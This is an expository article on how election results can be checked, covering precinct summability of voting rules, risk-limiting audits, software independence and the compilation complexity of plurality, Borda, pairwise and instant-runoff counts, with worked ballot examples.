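# Precinct summability, risk-limiting audits and checkable election outcomes

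## Ballots, counting rules and what it means to check a result

An election uses a counting rule to turn ballots into a result, and almost everywhere in the United States a computer does the counting. Outsiders can check the count by adding up the totals that polling places publish, by comparing a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result, or by verifying a cryptographic proof about encrypted votes. The counting rule partly determines which of these methods work and how well.

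How a result can be checked also depends on the secret ballot. In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) describe a conflict between two demands on elections: the public needs convincing evidence that the outcome is correct, but nobody may have evidence of how any given person voted. Voters must not be able to prove their own votes even if they want to, because a vote buyer or a bully could then ask for the proof. An election office therefore can't send each voter a record of their vote the way a bank sends its customers statements.

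### From the polling place to certification

In the United States, a voter first checks in at the poll book, the list of people eligible to vote at that polling place. A poll worker then hands them a paper ballot listing the contests for their precinct, the smallest area whose ballots officials count and report together. The voter fills in the ovals and feeds the ballot into an optical scanner.

The scanner interprets the marks and writes a cast vote record, the voting system's digital record of how it read one ballot. The federal standards institute, NIST, defines a common format for these records in *Cast Vote Records Common Data Format Specification Version 1* (2020). Under that format, a scanner usually makes one record per sheet, so a five-sheet ballot produces five. A record can hold several versions of the same votes: as scanned, after the software has applied the contest's rules,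 and after a person has settled a doubtful mark. It can also carry an identifier that the scanner prints on the paper, so someone can pull that sheet later and compare it with the record.

When the polls close, the scanner prints its totals on a paper tape, the simplest form of precinct report. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which advises states on running elections, describes the next steps in its *Guide to the Canvass*. Poll workers compare the number of voters checked in with the number of ballots cast, and confirm that cast, spoiled and unused ballots add up to the number the polling place received. Ballots and memory devices then go to the elections office with a log of everyone who handled them. The office publishes unofficial totals that night.

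The canvass turns those totals into official ones. Officials add late-arriving mail ballots and provisional ballots, which are cast by people whose eligibility poll workers could not settle on the spot. They check the unofficial results against the printed tapes and compare the number of voters with the number of ballots in each precinct, because a county's total can balance even when some voters received the wrong ballot. Most states also hold an audit. Certification, a signed statement that the results are a true account of the votes, usually comes last, though the order varies by place, according to the EAC's *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026).

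### The counting rules on eleven ballots

Suppose eleven voters rank three candidates, Ash, Birch and Cedar.

| Number of ballots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
| 2 | Birch | Cedar | Ash |
| 4 | Cedar | Birch | Ash |

Under plurality, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Ash wins here with five votes to Cedar's four and Birch's two, although six of the eleven voters put Ash last.

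Approval voting lets each voter mark any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most marks wins. The rankings above don't determine the result, because they don't show how many candidates each voter would approve. If everyone approves only a first choice, Ash wins as before. If everyone approves two candidates, Birch wins with all eleven marks. If only the two Birch voters approve a second candidate, Cedar wins with six.

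The Borda count gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second earns one and a third earns none. With *n* candidates, a first place earns *n* − 1. Birch wins with 13 points, and Ash and Cedar have 10 each.

Pairwise rules, also called Condorcet rules, treat the election as a set of two-candidate contests. They use the pairwise matrix, a table showing how many voters rank each candidate above each other candidate. Birch beats Ash by 6 to 5 and Cedar by 7 to 4. A candidate who beats every other is the Condorcet winner. There may be no such candidate, because majority preferences can form a cycle (Ash over Birch, Birch over Cedar, Cedar over Ash), and pairwise rules differ in how they choose a winner when this happens.

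Birch wins under both Borda and the pairwise rules, but the Borda and pairwise winners can differ. The encyclopedia entry *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 ballots in which one candidate has the highest Borda score, 44 points to 38, but loses head-to-head to the runner-up by 10 votes to 11.

Instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, counts first choices, eliminates the candidate with the fewest, and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to its next remaining choice. This repeats until one candidate is left. If Ash has 5 first choices, Cedar 4 and Birch 2, Birch is eliminated first, and if both Birch ballots rank Cedar next, Cedar beats Ash by 6 to 5. A ballot is "exhausted", and no longer counts, once all the candidates it ranks have been eliminated.

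The single transferable vote (STV) applies the same idea to contests with several seats. A candidate who reaches a set quota of votes takes a seat, and any votes above the quota pass to the next choices of that candidate's voters. When no remaining candidate has reached the quota, the one with the fewest votes is eliminated, as in an instant runoff.

The same eleven ballots, counted without error, can elect any of the three candidates depending on the rule. A result is correct or incorrect only relative to a rule, and the rule also affects how much an outsider can check. Under plurality, an outsider can find the winner by adding up the totals on the precinct tapes. First-choice totals from each precinct aren't enough for an instant runoff, because what happens after the first elimination depends on the lower rankings. Theorists say that plurality is summable and instant-runoff voting is not.

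### Three ways for a result to be wrong

In the instant-runoff count, Cedar beat Ash by 6 to 5. A clerk could swap the two numbers when copying down the last round. The scanner could misread the second choice on one of the Birch ballots as Ash, and then Ash would win by 6 to 5 even if every later sum was correct. Someone could also slip two extra ballots for Ash into the box. Ash would then have a majority, with seven first choices out of thirteen, and even a perfectly accurate hand count would confirm it.

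People often run these problems together under the heading of "checking the count", but they need different evidence.

| Check | Were the totals added correctly? | Do the machine records match the paper? | Does the paper hold the votes of eligible voters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published precinct totals | Yes, for summable rules | No | No |
| Published cast vote records | Yes, for any rule | No | No |
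| Full recount by hand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audit of a random sample | As far as the winner is concerned, if the audit is risk-limiting | Yes, within the limits of the sample | No |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes | There may be no paper; voters check how the system recorded their own votes | Only if outsiders can also check the list of voters |
| Canvass and compliance audit | In part | No | Yes |

Publishing vote data lets the public check only the arithmetic. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, show this with paperless touchscreen machines, which print their totals at the end of the day. The printout is good evidence of whether the precinct totals were later added correctly, but it is no check on the program that produced it. With cast vote records, the public can rerun the whole count. The Proportional Representation Foundation's *A Framework for Trusted Elections* builds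 on this by having an audit compare the ballot file with the paper ballots, after which anyone with a counting program can test the file against the announced result.

A recount repeats the tabulation, and it matters whether people or machines do it, because the same scanners can misread the same ballots in the same way again. Appel and Stark compare relying on the voting system's own electronic records to asking defendants whether they are guilty.

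Sample audits vary widely in strength. The MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* reports that, as of August 2026, thirty-six states require a traditional audit and seven require a risk-limiting one. Appel and Stark object that audits under state statutes generally give no assurance of catching a wrong outcome. By contrast, if the reported winner is wrong, a risk-limiting audit has a known minimum chance of leading to a full hand count, which then replaces the reported result. But a risk-limiting audit does not check whether the paper record is trustworthy, and Appel and Stark warn that an audit of an untrustworthy record could replace a correct winner with a wrong one.

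End-to-end verifiable voting systems use cryptography and rely on voters for part of the checking. Anyone can verify that the tally follows from the collected votes, but only the voter can verify that the system recorded her choice correctly, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many voters check. Finding her own vote in the collection doesn't tell a voter whether anyone cast votes in the names of people who didn't vote. Bernhard and colleagues treat protection against this as a separate property, eligibility verifiability.

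The remaining check is on the ballots themselves. The EAC makes the same distinction between audits and recounts, which confirm the tabulation, and the canvass, which assesses the eligibility of each ballot. Appel and Stark want a stricter version, the compliance audit. Officials count the physical sheets without relying on the voting system's total, check that no polling place returned more ballots than its poll book has signatures, review the signature checks on mail ballots, and compare the numbers on the ballot-box seals with the log. Every other row of the table depends on these checks, which involve little mathematics.

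The word "audit" also causes confusion because its meaning varies. In *Election Auditing*, Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues (2023) use it to include evidence that only eligible voters took part. In most state laws on post-election audits, it means checking the tabulation. An election can therefore count as audited under one definition but not the other.

### Software independence and evidence-based elections

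Testing voting machines before an election cannot replace checking the result afterward, because nobody can prove at a reasonable cost that the machines are free of error. They run on millions of lines of code and need new programming for every election. That programming typically comes from a memory card or USB stick, so even a machine that is never connected to the internet can pick up malicious software.

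Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, call a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed fault in its software cannot change the outcome in a way that nobody could detect. In the journal version of the paper, Rivest (2008) asks, as a thought experiment, whether an adversary who could secretly replace every program in the system could rig the election without fear of detection. The adversary could do this with a paperless touchscreen machine, but not with hand-marked ballots and a scanner, because the paper can still be counted. Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". A strong form of the definition also requires that officials can correct a detected error without rerunning the election.

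Software independence went into the US Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, whose 2021 version extends it to hardware. Most of its critics share its aims, and the sharpest dispute is over who detects the errors. Rivest counted ballot-marking devices, touchscreens that print a filled-in ballot for the voter to check, as software-independent because he assumed that enough voters would notice a wrong printout. Appel and Stark cite an experiment in which the machine deliberately altered one vote on every ballot and only 7% of voters noticed. At that rate, a device hacked to steal 5% of the votes in a contest would still steal 4.65%, and about one voter in 285 would complain. Those voters cannot prove that the machine erred, and no official will cancel an election on their word. The fraud is detectable in the sense of the definition, but detecting it does not lead to a remedy, so the definition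 includes systems it was meant to exclude. Appel and Stark have the stronger argument, because the experiment contradicts Rivest's assumption about voters.

In *A Declaration of Software Independence*, Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) found other gaps when they formalized the definition. Read literally, the definition admits a system that raises an alarm after every election, because it doesn't penalize false alarms. It is also unclear which software the definition covers. Rivest argued that an electronic poll book without a paper record fails the test, because auditors would have to trust its software for the number of people who voted. Jamroga and colleagues, following what they take to be the spirit of the original, confine the test to software that records votes, applies the counting rule and reports the result. On their reading, a system can be fully software-independent even if the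 list of eligible voters depends on software that nobody can check.

They also distinguish a verifiable system from a verified election. A state can securely store perfect paper ballots and never look at them. Evidence-based elections, an idea that Appel and Stark credit to a 2012 article by Philip Stark and David Wagner, require officials to find the true winner and give the public convincing evidence that they did. Jamroga and colleagues add that officials who cannot do this must admit it. In practice, this means paper ballots that voters have actually checked, proof that the ballots stayed intact, and an audit or hand count that checks the result against them.

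Risk-limiting audits need complete and accurate ballot records, and even a sound method loses its guarantee if the list of ballots is wrong. *Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button* (2026), a study of US election workers, found that poor interfaces lead workers to submit wrong information.

### Why auditors check the winner and not the totals

Officials owe the public evidence of the outcome, meaning who won (or, in some contests, who goes through to a runoff), but not of the exact number of votes for each candidate.

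One reason is that vote totals are rarely exactly right. Scanners miss faint marks, and people reading the same ballots by hand also make mistakes. In Minnesota's 2008 US Senate election, with 2.4 million votes cast, the scanners agreed with the hand recount to 99.99%, according to figures cited by Appel and Stark. Even accuracy that high leaves room for a couple of hundred discrepancies. An audit that required perfect agreement would fail almost every large election, including those where nothing important went wrong. Some officials defend their audits as a test of whether the machines work correctly. Appel and Stark reply that machines never work perfectly, and that what matters is whether they worked well enough in this election to find the winner.

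How accurate a count needs to be depends on the margin. In California's 2018 primary for governor, the top two candidates advanced, and John Cox beat Antonio Villaraigosa for second place by 618,215 votes, with about 7.06 million ballots cast. An error rate of one in ten thousand would affect about 700 ballots. Even if every error had turned a Villaraigosa vote into a Cox vote, correcting them would narrow the gap by only about 1,400 votes.

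The other reason is labor, since confirming an exact total means looking at every ballot, while a modest random sample can show that a lead of that size is real. Recounts are meant to check the totals, and states tend to require them when the totals could matter. Arizona, for example, requires one when the two leading candidates are within half a percentage point. In a contest that close, errors too small to notice elsewhere can decide who wins, and an audit of the outcome may also end in a full hand count.

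## Which rules let local results be added up

An election's winner is easiest to check when anyone can work it out from the figures that precincts post on election night. Plurality allows this. Another rule does too if each precinct can fill in a table without knowing the results elsewhere, and the sum of those tables identifies the winner.

### What "summable" means

A counting rule is summable if there is a short table for any group of ballots that meets two conditions. The table for two groups together is the sum, cell by cell, of their separate tables, and the table for all the ballots determines the winner. If *T*(*P*) is the table for a group of ballots *P*, and *P* + *Q* means two groups put together, then

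*T*(*P* + *Q*) = *T*(*P*) + *T*(*Q*),

and whenever *T*(*P*) = *T*(*Q*), *P* and *Q* elect the same candidate.

Under these conditions, replacing one precinct's ballots with another set that has the same table can't change the winner, however everyone else voted. To show that a table is inadequate, you therefore only need to find two sets of ballots that share a table but produce different winners when the same extra ballots are added to each. Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet (2026) build their theory on this idea in *Voting Compilation Revisited*, calling two sets of ballots equivalent under a rule if adding the same ballots to both could never make their winners differ.

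The table has to be short, because otherwise nearly every rule would qualify as summable. Each precinct could report how many voters cast each possible ranking, and the sums would give the winner under any rule that treats all voters alike. But ten candidates have 3,628,800 complete rankings, far more than any precinct has voters. Electowiki's *Summability criterion*, a wiki page by voting-reform enthusiasts, therefore requires that the table grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of candidates, and only with the logarithm of the number of voters. *Precinct Summability*, testimony to the Vermont legislature from an advocate of pairwise rules, uses the more practical standard that the tallies be few enough to post at the polling place. The two standards can give different results for a three-candidate race, because a limit on how fast the table grows doesn't limit its size in any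 one small race.

### Four rules that pass

Suppose the eleven voters who ranked Ash, Birch and Cedar live in two precincts. North has four Ash-Birch-Cedar ballots, one Birch-Cedar-Ash and one Cedar-Birch-Ash. South has one Ash-Birch-Cedar, one Birch-Cedar-Ash and three Cedar-Birch-Ash.

| Count | North | South | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices (Ash, Birch, Cedar) | 4, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3 | 5, 2, 4 |
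| Borda points (Ash, Birch, Cedar) | 8, 7, 3 | 2, 6, 7 | 10, 13, 10 |
| Ash against Birch | 4–2 | 1–4 | 5–6 |
| Ash against Cedar | 4–2 | 1–4 | 5–6 |
| Birch against Cedar | 5–1 | 2–3 | 7–4 |

The sums match the totals for the whole electorate, so Ash wins under plurality and Birch wins under Borda and the pairwise rules. Approval voting needs the same kind of list as plurality, but one ballot can add to several entries.

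In the pairwise matrix, a ballot that ranks candidate A above candidate B adds 1 to the cell for A over B and nothing to the cell for B over A. A ballot that ranks them equal adds nothing to either cell. Adding up a candidate's pairwise votes also gives their Borda score, because a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below them on a ballot. Birch's 13 points come from the 6 ballots that rank Birch above Ash and the 7 that rank Birch above Cedar.

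The pairwise matrix does not record first choices. One a-b-c ballot and one c-b-a ballot produce a 1–1 tie between every two candidates, and so do one b-a-c ballot and one c-a-b ballot. But the first choices go to a and c in the first case and to b and c in the second. This is why the matrix is not enough to count an instant runoff.

*The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose* (Bristow-Johnson, 2023) gives the matrix for the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Bob Kiss won under instant-runoff voting, but Andy Montroll beat him head to head by 4,064 to 3,476. Montroll also beat Kurt Wright by 4,597 to 3,664 and a fourth candidate by 4,570 to 2,997. Bristow-Johnson, who campaigns for pairwise rules, compiled these figures from the city's ballot files, but precincts could have posted their own subtotals for anyone to add.

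### Why a list of head-to-head winners is not enough

The Copeland rule elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests. Once all the ballots are in, the result depends only on who beats whom, not by how much. But a list of who beats whom in each precinct isn't enough to determine the overall winner.

In a precinct with three voters and two candidates, *a* and *b*, a list of pairwise winners contains only "*a* beats *b*" whether *a* wins 3–0 or 2–1. If two more ballots arrive, both for *b*, then *a* wins 3–2 in the first case and *b* wins 3–2 in the second. Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet conclude that this list can't be the minimal summary for any voting rule, because the lists of two groups don't determine the list for both together.

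The Copeland rule needs the whole pairwise matrix. *Compiling the votes of a subelectorate*, an earlier paper by Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues, proves this for every rule that uses only the matrix and always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Suppose *N* voters prefer *x* to *y* in one group of *m* ballots, and fewer than *N* do in a second group of *m* ballots. Add the same *m* + 1 ballots to each group, with *x* first and *y* second on *m* + 1 − *N* of them, and *y* first and *x* second on the other *N*. Each group now has 2*m* + 1 ballots. In the first group, *x* beats *y* by *m* + 1 to *m*. In the second, *x* gets at most *m* votes against *y* and loses. In both groups, *x* and *y* beat everyone else, because they hold the top two places on all the added ballots, which are a majority in each group. The rule must therefore elect *x* in the first group and *y* in the second,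 so a summary without the exact number would give the wrong winner in one of them.

For almost any reasonable rule, knowing each precinct's local winner isn't enough to determine the overall winner. Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet find an exception, the omninomination rule, which elects the earliest candidate on a fixed list whom at least one voter ranked first. Under this rule, the overall winner is whichever local winner comes earliest on the list.

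### An instant runoff that the usual tables cannot settle

With four candidates, each precinct's first-choice counts and pairwise matrix are not always enough to determine the winner under instant-runoff voting, even though the method starts with first choices and ends with a head-to-head contest.

Outside one precinct, 30 ballots rank the candidates a-b-c-d, 30 rank them b-a-c-d and 31 rank them c-a-b-d. The 20 voters in that precinct all rank *d* first. They cast either 10 d-a-b-c ballots and 10 d-c-b-a ballots, or 10 d-b-a-c ballots and 10 d-c-a-b ballots.

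Either way, the precinct posts 20 first choices for *d* and a matrix in which *d* beats every rival 20–0 and *a*, *b* and *c* tie with one another 10–10. The full count of 111 ballots goes as follows.

| Stage | 10 d-a-b-c and 10 d-c-b-a | 10 d-b-a-c and 10 d-c-a-b |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | a 30, b 30, c 31, d 20 | a 30, b 30, c 31, d 20 |
| After *d* goes out | a 40, b 30, c 41 | a 30, b 40, c 41 |
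| Next to go out | *b*, whose 30 ballots pass to *a* | *a*, whose 30 ballots pass to *b* |
| Final round | a 70, c 41 | b 70, c 41 |
| Winner | *a* | *b* |

The precinct's two possible sets of ballots are the pairs from the Ash, Birch and Cedar discussion, repeated ten times with *d* ranked first on each ballot. While *d* is in the race, the first-choice count leaves out these voters' next choices. Those choices decide who survives once *d* is eliminated, but the matrix doesn't contain them. A pairwise rule avoids this problem and elects *a* both times, since *a* beats *b* by 71 to 40, *c* by 70 to 41 and *d* by 91 to 20.

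Tuynman and Mathieu (2026) faced the same problem in *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems*, where they design statistical tests for opinion polls that compare candidates in pairs. They restrict their tests to rules whose winner can be determined from the matrix of pairwise comparisons, and note that this excludes some voting systems.

The missing figure is the number of ballots that rank *a* above both *b* and *c*, which is 10 in one case and 0 in the other. In general, according to Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet, an instant runoff needs, for each candidate and each set of rivals, the number of voters who rank that candidate above the entire set. These counts add up across precincts, and they are sufficient because at any stage a ballot counts for the candidate it ranks above everyone else still in the race.

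The 111-ballot example rules out only one kind of table, but the general result covers every kind. Any table that works must let someone recover all of these counts, and their number more than doubles with each extra candidate, which is why theorists call the rule non-summable.

### Runoffs that do add up

With three candidates, an instant runoff has at most one elimination before the final, so three first-choice totals and the six cells of the pairwise matrix are enough to determine the result. For the eleven voters in North and South, the summed first choices eliminate Birch, and the summed matrix then shows Cedar beating Ash. A precinct could easily post these nine numbers, so nobody has to move ballots or ballot files. The usual statement that instant-runoff results can't be added up is therefore wrong for races with three candidates.

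Plurality with a runoff, held on ranked ballots, sends the two candidates with the most first choices straight to a final. First choices and the pairwise matrix are enough here however many candidates there are. Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues prove that the rule needs both parts in full. If two groups of ballots differ in their first choices, extra ballots can be chosen that put different candidates in the final, and if they differ in a pairwise count, extra ballots can put those two candidates in the final and make the difference decisive. With the 111 ballots, *c* reaches the final and *a* and *b* tie for the other place. Whoever gets it then beats *c* by 70 to 41, and the unknown rankings in the precinct don't affect this at all. (In countries where voters return to the polls for a second round, each round is simply a plurality count.)

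STAR voting ("score then automatic runoff") has a similar structure. Voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, the two with the highest total scores become finalists, and each ballot then counts for the finalist it scores higher. According to STAR Voting, the campaign for the method, a precinct needs to report each candidate's total score and a preference matrix. This is correct, because the totals identify the finalists and one pair of cells in the matrix decides between them. A precinct doesn't have to wait for scores from elsewhere, because it can count every possible final in advance.

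A rule can also be summable even when its scores can't be added across precincts. Some rules elect the candidate with the highest median grade. Precinct medians are not enough to calculate the overall median, but Electowiki notes that precincts can instead report how many times each candidate received each grade. Adding these counts gives the totals needed to find each candidate's median.

### Winning every district and losing the election

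A voting rule is summable if local tables of votes can be added together to find the overall winner. People often confuse this with the consistency criterion, under which a candidate who wins every part of a divided electorate must also win the whole.

*Example to demonstrate why IRV cannot be counted in precincts*, from a website that campaigns for range voting (a rule that adds up scores), confuses inconsistency with a lack of usable precinct subtotals. In one district, six voters list only *a*, four list only *b* and three rank c-b-a. Candidate *c* is eliminated and *b* wins 7–6. The other district is the same with *a* and *c* exchanged, so *b* also wins there 7–6. In the combined count, *a* and *c* have nine first choices each and *b* has eight, so *b* is eliminated despite winning both districts. This shows that instant-runoff voting is inconsistent, but precincts can still produce usable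 subtotals. With three candidates, the nine numbers from each district can be added together, and here they give the correct result, a 9–9 tie between *a* and *c*.

Pairwise rules also fail the criterion, although they are summable. One such rule elects the Condorcet winner or, if there is none, the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Suppose one district has four a-b-c ballots, three b-c-a and three c-a-b, and another has three a-c-b and two c-a-b. Candidate a wins in each district, but c wins when the ballots are combined.

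| Contest | First district | Second district | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | 7–3 | 5–0 | 12–3 |
| *b* against *c* | 7–3 | 0–5 | 7–8 |
| *c* against *a* | 6–4 | 2–3 | 8–7 |

The first district has a cycle, and *a* wins there because its defeat is the narrowest. In the second district, *a* beats both rivals. Adding the two districts' matrices gives the correct overall winner, *c*, who beats both rivals in the combined count despite winning neither district.

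Rules that give points for positions, such as plurality and Borda, are consistent, because a candidate with the highest total in each part of the electorate has the highest total overall. *Combining Voting Rules Together* (2012) examines a method that elects a candidate if two rules agree on the winner and otherwise holds a runoff between their winners. Combining any two different positional rules this way breaks consistency. When the rules are plurality and veto, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, the result can still be computed from first-place counts, last-place counts and the pairwise matrix, all of which can be added across precincts.

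A result from Tuynman and Mathieu helps explain the difference. They express the matrix as shares of voters, so the matrix for two districts together is a weighted average of the separate ones. The matrices that make a given candidate the Borda winner form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them also makes that candidate the winner. The corresponding set is not convex for the Schulze rule, a pairwise method that compares chains of head-to-head results.

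Even a consistent rule can elect someone who wins no precinct. Ash won North and Cedar won South on Borda points, but Birch won overall.

### Should a voting rule have to be summable?

Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues argue for summable rules. In a small district, party delegates can watch the count and confirm the local result. Newspapers print the local results, and any voter can add them up. If a rule required each district to publish a count for every possible ranking, this checking would become impractical, and the authors suspect that voters might be reluctant to accept the rule.

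Campaigners also make practical arguments for summability. STAR Voting says that officials can check their work as they go and release running totals the same night, and that an odd result in one precinct often prompts a recount. Bristow-Johnson objects to moving ballot data to a central office out of public view when precincts could give subtotals directly to the press and campaigns.

Some of these claims go too far. STAR Voting says that elections crossing county or state lines must use a summable method to comply with laws on local counting, yet Maine and Alaska both hold statewide ranked-choice elections. It also says that ranked-choice voting cannot produce meaningful results from only some of the ballots. *Best Practices for Releasing RCV Election Results* (2024), by FairVote and the Ranked Choice Voting Resource Center, gives a counterexample. Both organizations promote or support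 ranked-choice voting, and they recommend running the whole count on whatever ballots are available, starting on election night. San Francisco did this in its June 2018 election for mayor. With about 30% of ballots counted, London Breed led Mark Leno by ten points in first choices but by less than five in the final round. Later that night, with just over 60% counted, Leno was ahead by less than a point. Breed eventually won with 50.55%. The preliminary counts showed that the race was close, which first choices alone would have hidden. But such counts cannot be added together, because new ballots can change who is eliminated in any round.

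Supporters of ranked-choice voting also answer the complaint about delay. FairVote's *79% of jurisdictions release RCV results within 24 hours* reports that 31 of 39 places had released ranked-choice results by the day after the election, and attributes longer waits to officials' choices, such as holding the count until every absentee ballot arrives. This is good evidence that central counting can be fast, but an outsider can't tell from the speed of a count whether the data from each precinct reached the center unchanged.

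The Ranked Choice Voting Resource Center supports the method, and its *Speeding Up RCV Results Production* (2024) acknowledges that the count needs the full rankings, not just local summary totals. In the procedure that the Virginia Department of Elections describes, the precinct scanner reports first choices on its tape and saves the cast vote records on a flash drive, so the tape shows only part of what decides the election. In the 111-ballot election, someone could change the winner from *a* to *b* by replacing the 10 d-a-b-c and 10 d-c-b-a ballots on the drive with 10 d-b-a-c and 10 d-c-a-b, without contradicting any figure on the tape.

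After the count, officials know the order of elimination and can publish each precinct's totals for every round. In the 111-ballot election, with *a* as the winner, the precinct would report 20 for *d* in the first round, 10 for *a*, none for *b* and 10 for *c* in the second, and 10 each for *a* and *c* in the third. These totals are few, can be added across precincts, and let anyone confirm every elimination. The rule still isn't summable, because which totals a precinct should report depends on the results everywhere else. Counting centers can also report round by round during the count, with a national office telling them whom to eliminate next, as in Irish presidential elections. The range-voting campaigners reply that this is still central counting, and that one very close elimination could keep every center waiting for the last absentee ballots.

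A fuller remedy is to publish the cast vote records, so that the public can rerun the count. FairVote and the Ranked Choice Voting Resource Center list sixteen jurisdictions that do so once results are complete, and San Francisco does it with every release of results. Unlike a summable table, these records can be used to test the result under any rule. Publishing them raises problems for ballot secrecy, so the two organizations advise merging precincts with ten or fewer votes. If the file identifies precincts, outsiders can also compare its first choices with the posted tapes.

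There is no such independent figure to check the lower rankings against, and this is the strongest argument for summability. But the benefit is narrower than campaigners suggest. A posted matrix would expose a drive altered on the way to the central office if the change affected the matrix. Like any precinct total, it would not show whether the scanner read the ballots correctly.

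## The smallest summary each rule needs

A precinct's posted pairwise matrix for ten candidates contains 90 numbers. A better-designed table might serve the same purpose with fewer, and an instant runoff must need more, but it isn't obvious how many. In 2009, Chevaleyre and colleagues introduced compilation complexity to measure this minimum. It is the least number of bits that a precinct must keep from its ballots so that anyone can still find the winner once the other ballots arrive.

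### Counting equivalence classes

The equivalence relation from the previous section sorts all possible groups of *m* ballots into classes. Two groups in the same class always elect the same winner when the same further ballots are added to both. If there are *g* classes, the compilation complexity is log *g*, rounded up (logarithms here are base 2).

A precinct can number the classes from 1 to *g* and send the number of its class, which takes log *g* bits. With fewer bits, there would be fewer possible messages than classes, so two groups of ballots from different classes would produce the same message. Some set of extra ballots gives those two groups different winners. The central office would have the same message and the same extra ballots in both cases, so it could not name the right winner in both.

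A rule that always elects the same person has one class and needs no bits. A rule that treats voters alike never needs more than the number of ballots cast for each possible ranking. Chevaleyre and colleagues (2026) prove that no shorter summary works for the modal rule, which elects the candidate at the top of the most common ranking.

### Why plurality needs every first-choice count

If two groups have the same first-choice counts, plurality gives them the same winner whatever ballots arrive later. The converse takes a small construction. Suppose candidate *x* has more first choices in group *P* than in group *Q*. Both groups contain *m* ballots, so some other candidate *y* must have fewer first choices in *P* than in *Q*. Write *P*(*x*) for the number of first choices that *x* has in *P*, and add these ballots to both groups:

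- *m* − *P*(*x*) + 1 ballots with *x* first
- *m* − *P*(*y*) ballots with *y* first

In *P*, *x* now has *m* + 1 votes, *y* has *m*, and nobody else has more than *m*, so *x* wins. In *Q*, *x* has at most *m* and *y* has at least *m* + 1, so *y* wins.

The North precinct had four first choices for Ash, one for Birch and one for Cedar. Suppose counts of three, two and one would have produced the same summary. If we add three ballots for Ash and five for Birch, Ash wins 7 to 6 with the true counts, but Birch wins 7 to 6 with the other counts.

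The number of classes is therefore the number of ways to divide *m* ballots among *p* candidates. With 1,000 ballots and ten candidates there are about 2.9 × 10²¹ ways, so the shortest possible message has 72 bits, compared with 100 for ten separate ten-bit counts. The message can be shorter because the counts must add up to 1,000, but no election office would give up a readable list to save 28 bits.

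### Points, pairs and runoffs

For the Borda count, a precinct has to report each candidate's points total. With *m* ballots and *p* candidates, the totals add up to *mp*(*p* − 1)/2, so *p* − 1 of them determine the last.

The construction in the previous section showed that two groups with different matrices are never equivalent under a pairwise rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, so the size of the smallest summary depends on how many matrices are possible. Each of the *p*(*p* − 1)/2 pairs has a count between 0 and *m*, so *p*(*p* − 1)/2 × log(*m* + 1) bits are enough. Some combinations of counts can't occur. For example, if two of three voters prefer *x* to *y* and two prefer *y* to *z*, at least one must prefer *x* to *z*.

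To show that a great many matrices do occur, Chevaleyre and colleagues use pairs of ballots that almost cancel out. One ballot ranks *i* first, *j* second and then the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest first, in reverse order, followed by *i* and then *j*. The two ballots cancel out in every contest except *i* against *j*, where together they raise *i*'s lead by two. A precinct's *m*/2 pairs of ballots can be divided among the contests in any way, and each division produces a different matrix.

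The 2009 paper concluded that these rules need on the order of *p*² log *m* bits. Xia and Conitzer (2010), in *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, found a bug in the proof and replaced it with an argument that works when there are somewhat more ballots than candidates (*m* of at least *p*^(1+ε) for some positive ε). Some condition of this kind is unavoidable because a summary never needs more bits than the ballots themselves, and two ballots ranking a hundred candidates contain only about 1,050 bits.

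| Rule | What the precinct must report | Bits, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First-choice counts | *p* log(1 + *m*/*p*) + *m* log(1 + *p*/*m*) |
| Borda | Points totals | *p* log(*mp*) |
| Pairwise rules that elect the Condorcet winner | Pairwise matrix | *p*² log *m*, given enough ballots |
| Plurality with runoff | First-choice counts and pairwise matrix | *p*² log *m*, given enough ballots |
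| Instant-runoff voting | A count for each candidate and each set of rivals | Between *B* and *p* × *B*, where *B* = 2^*p* log(1 + *m*/2^*p*) + *m* log(1 + 2^*p*/*m*) |

Plurality with a runoff needs a summary no larger than a pairwise rule's, up to a constant factor, because the *p* extra counts are few compared with the entries in the pairwise matrix.

### What an instant runoff needs

The instant-runoff counts from the previous section form a table with an entry for each candidate *x* and each set *A* of rivals, giving the number of ballots that rank *x* above everyone in *A*. Chevaleyre and colleagues call this table best-from-subset. The entry is *x*'s first-choice count when *A* contains all the rivals, and a cell of the pairwise matrix when *A* contains only one. The entries for sets in between give *x*'s tally at every other stage that the count might reach.

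Nothing smaller will do. Suppose two groups of *m* ballots differ in one entry. Then there is a set *Z* of candidates such that, with *Z* out of the race, the groups give somebody different numbers of votes. Both groups still have *m* votes in total, so one candidate, *x*, has fewer votes in the first group than in the second, and another, *y*, has more. Now add these ballots to both groups:

- 3*m* ballots with *x* first and *y* second
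- roughly 3*m* ballots with *y* first and *x* second, the exact number chosen so that *y* leads *x* by one vote in the first group once *Z* is out
- 4*m* + 2 ballots for each other candidate outside *Z*, with *x* and *y* in the next two places

The members of *Z* gain no first choices and drop out first. In the first group, *x* drops out next, being one vote behind *y* with everyone else well ahead. The ballots for *x* pass to *y*, who wins. In the second group, *x* is ahead of *y*, so *y* drops out and *x* wins. The 111-ballot election was a small case of this, with *d* as the only member of *Z*.

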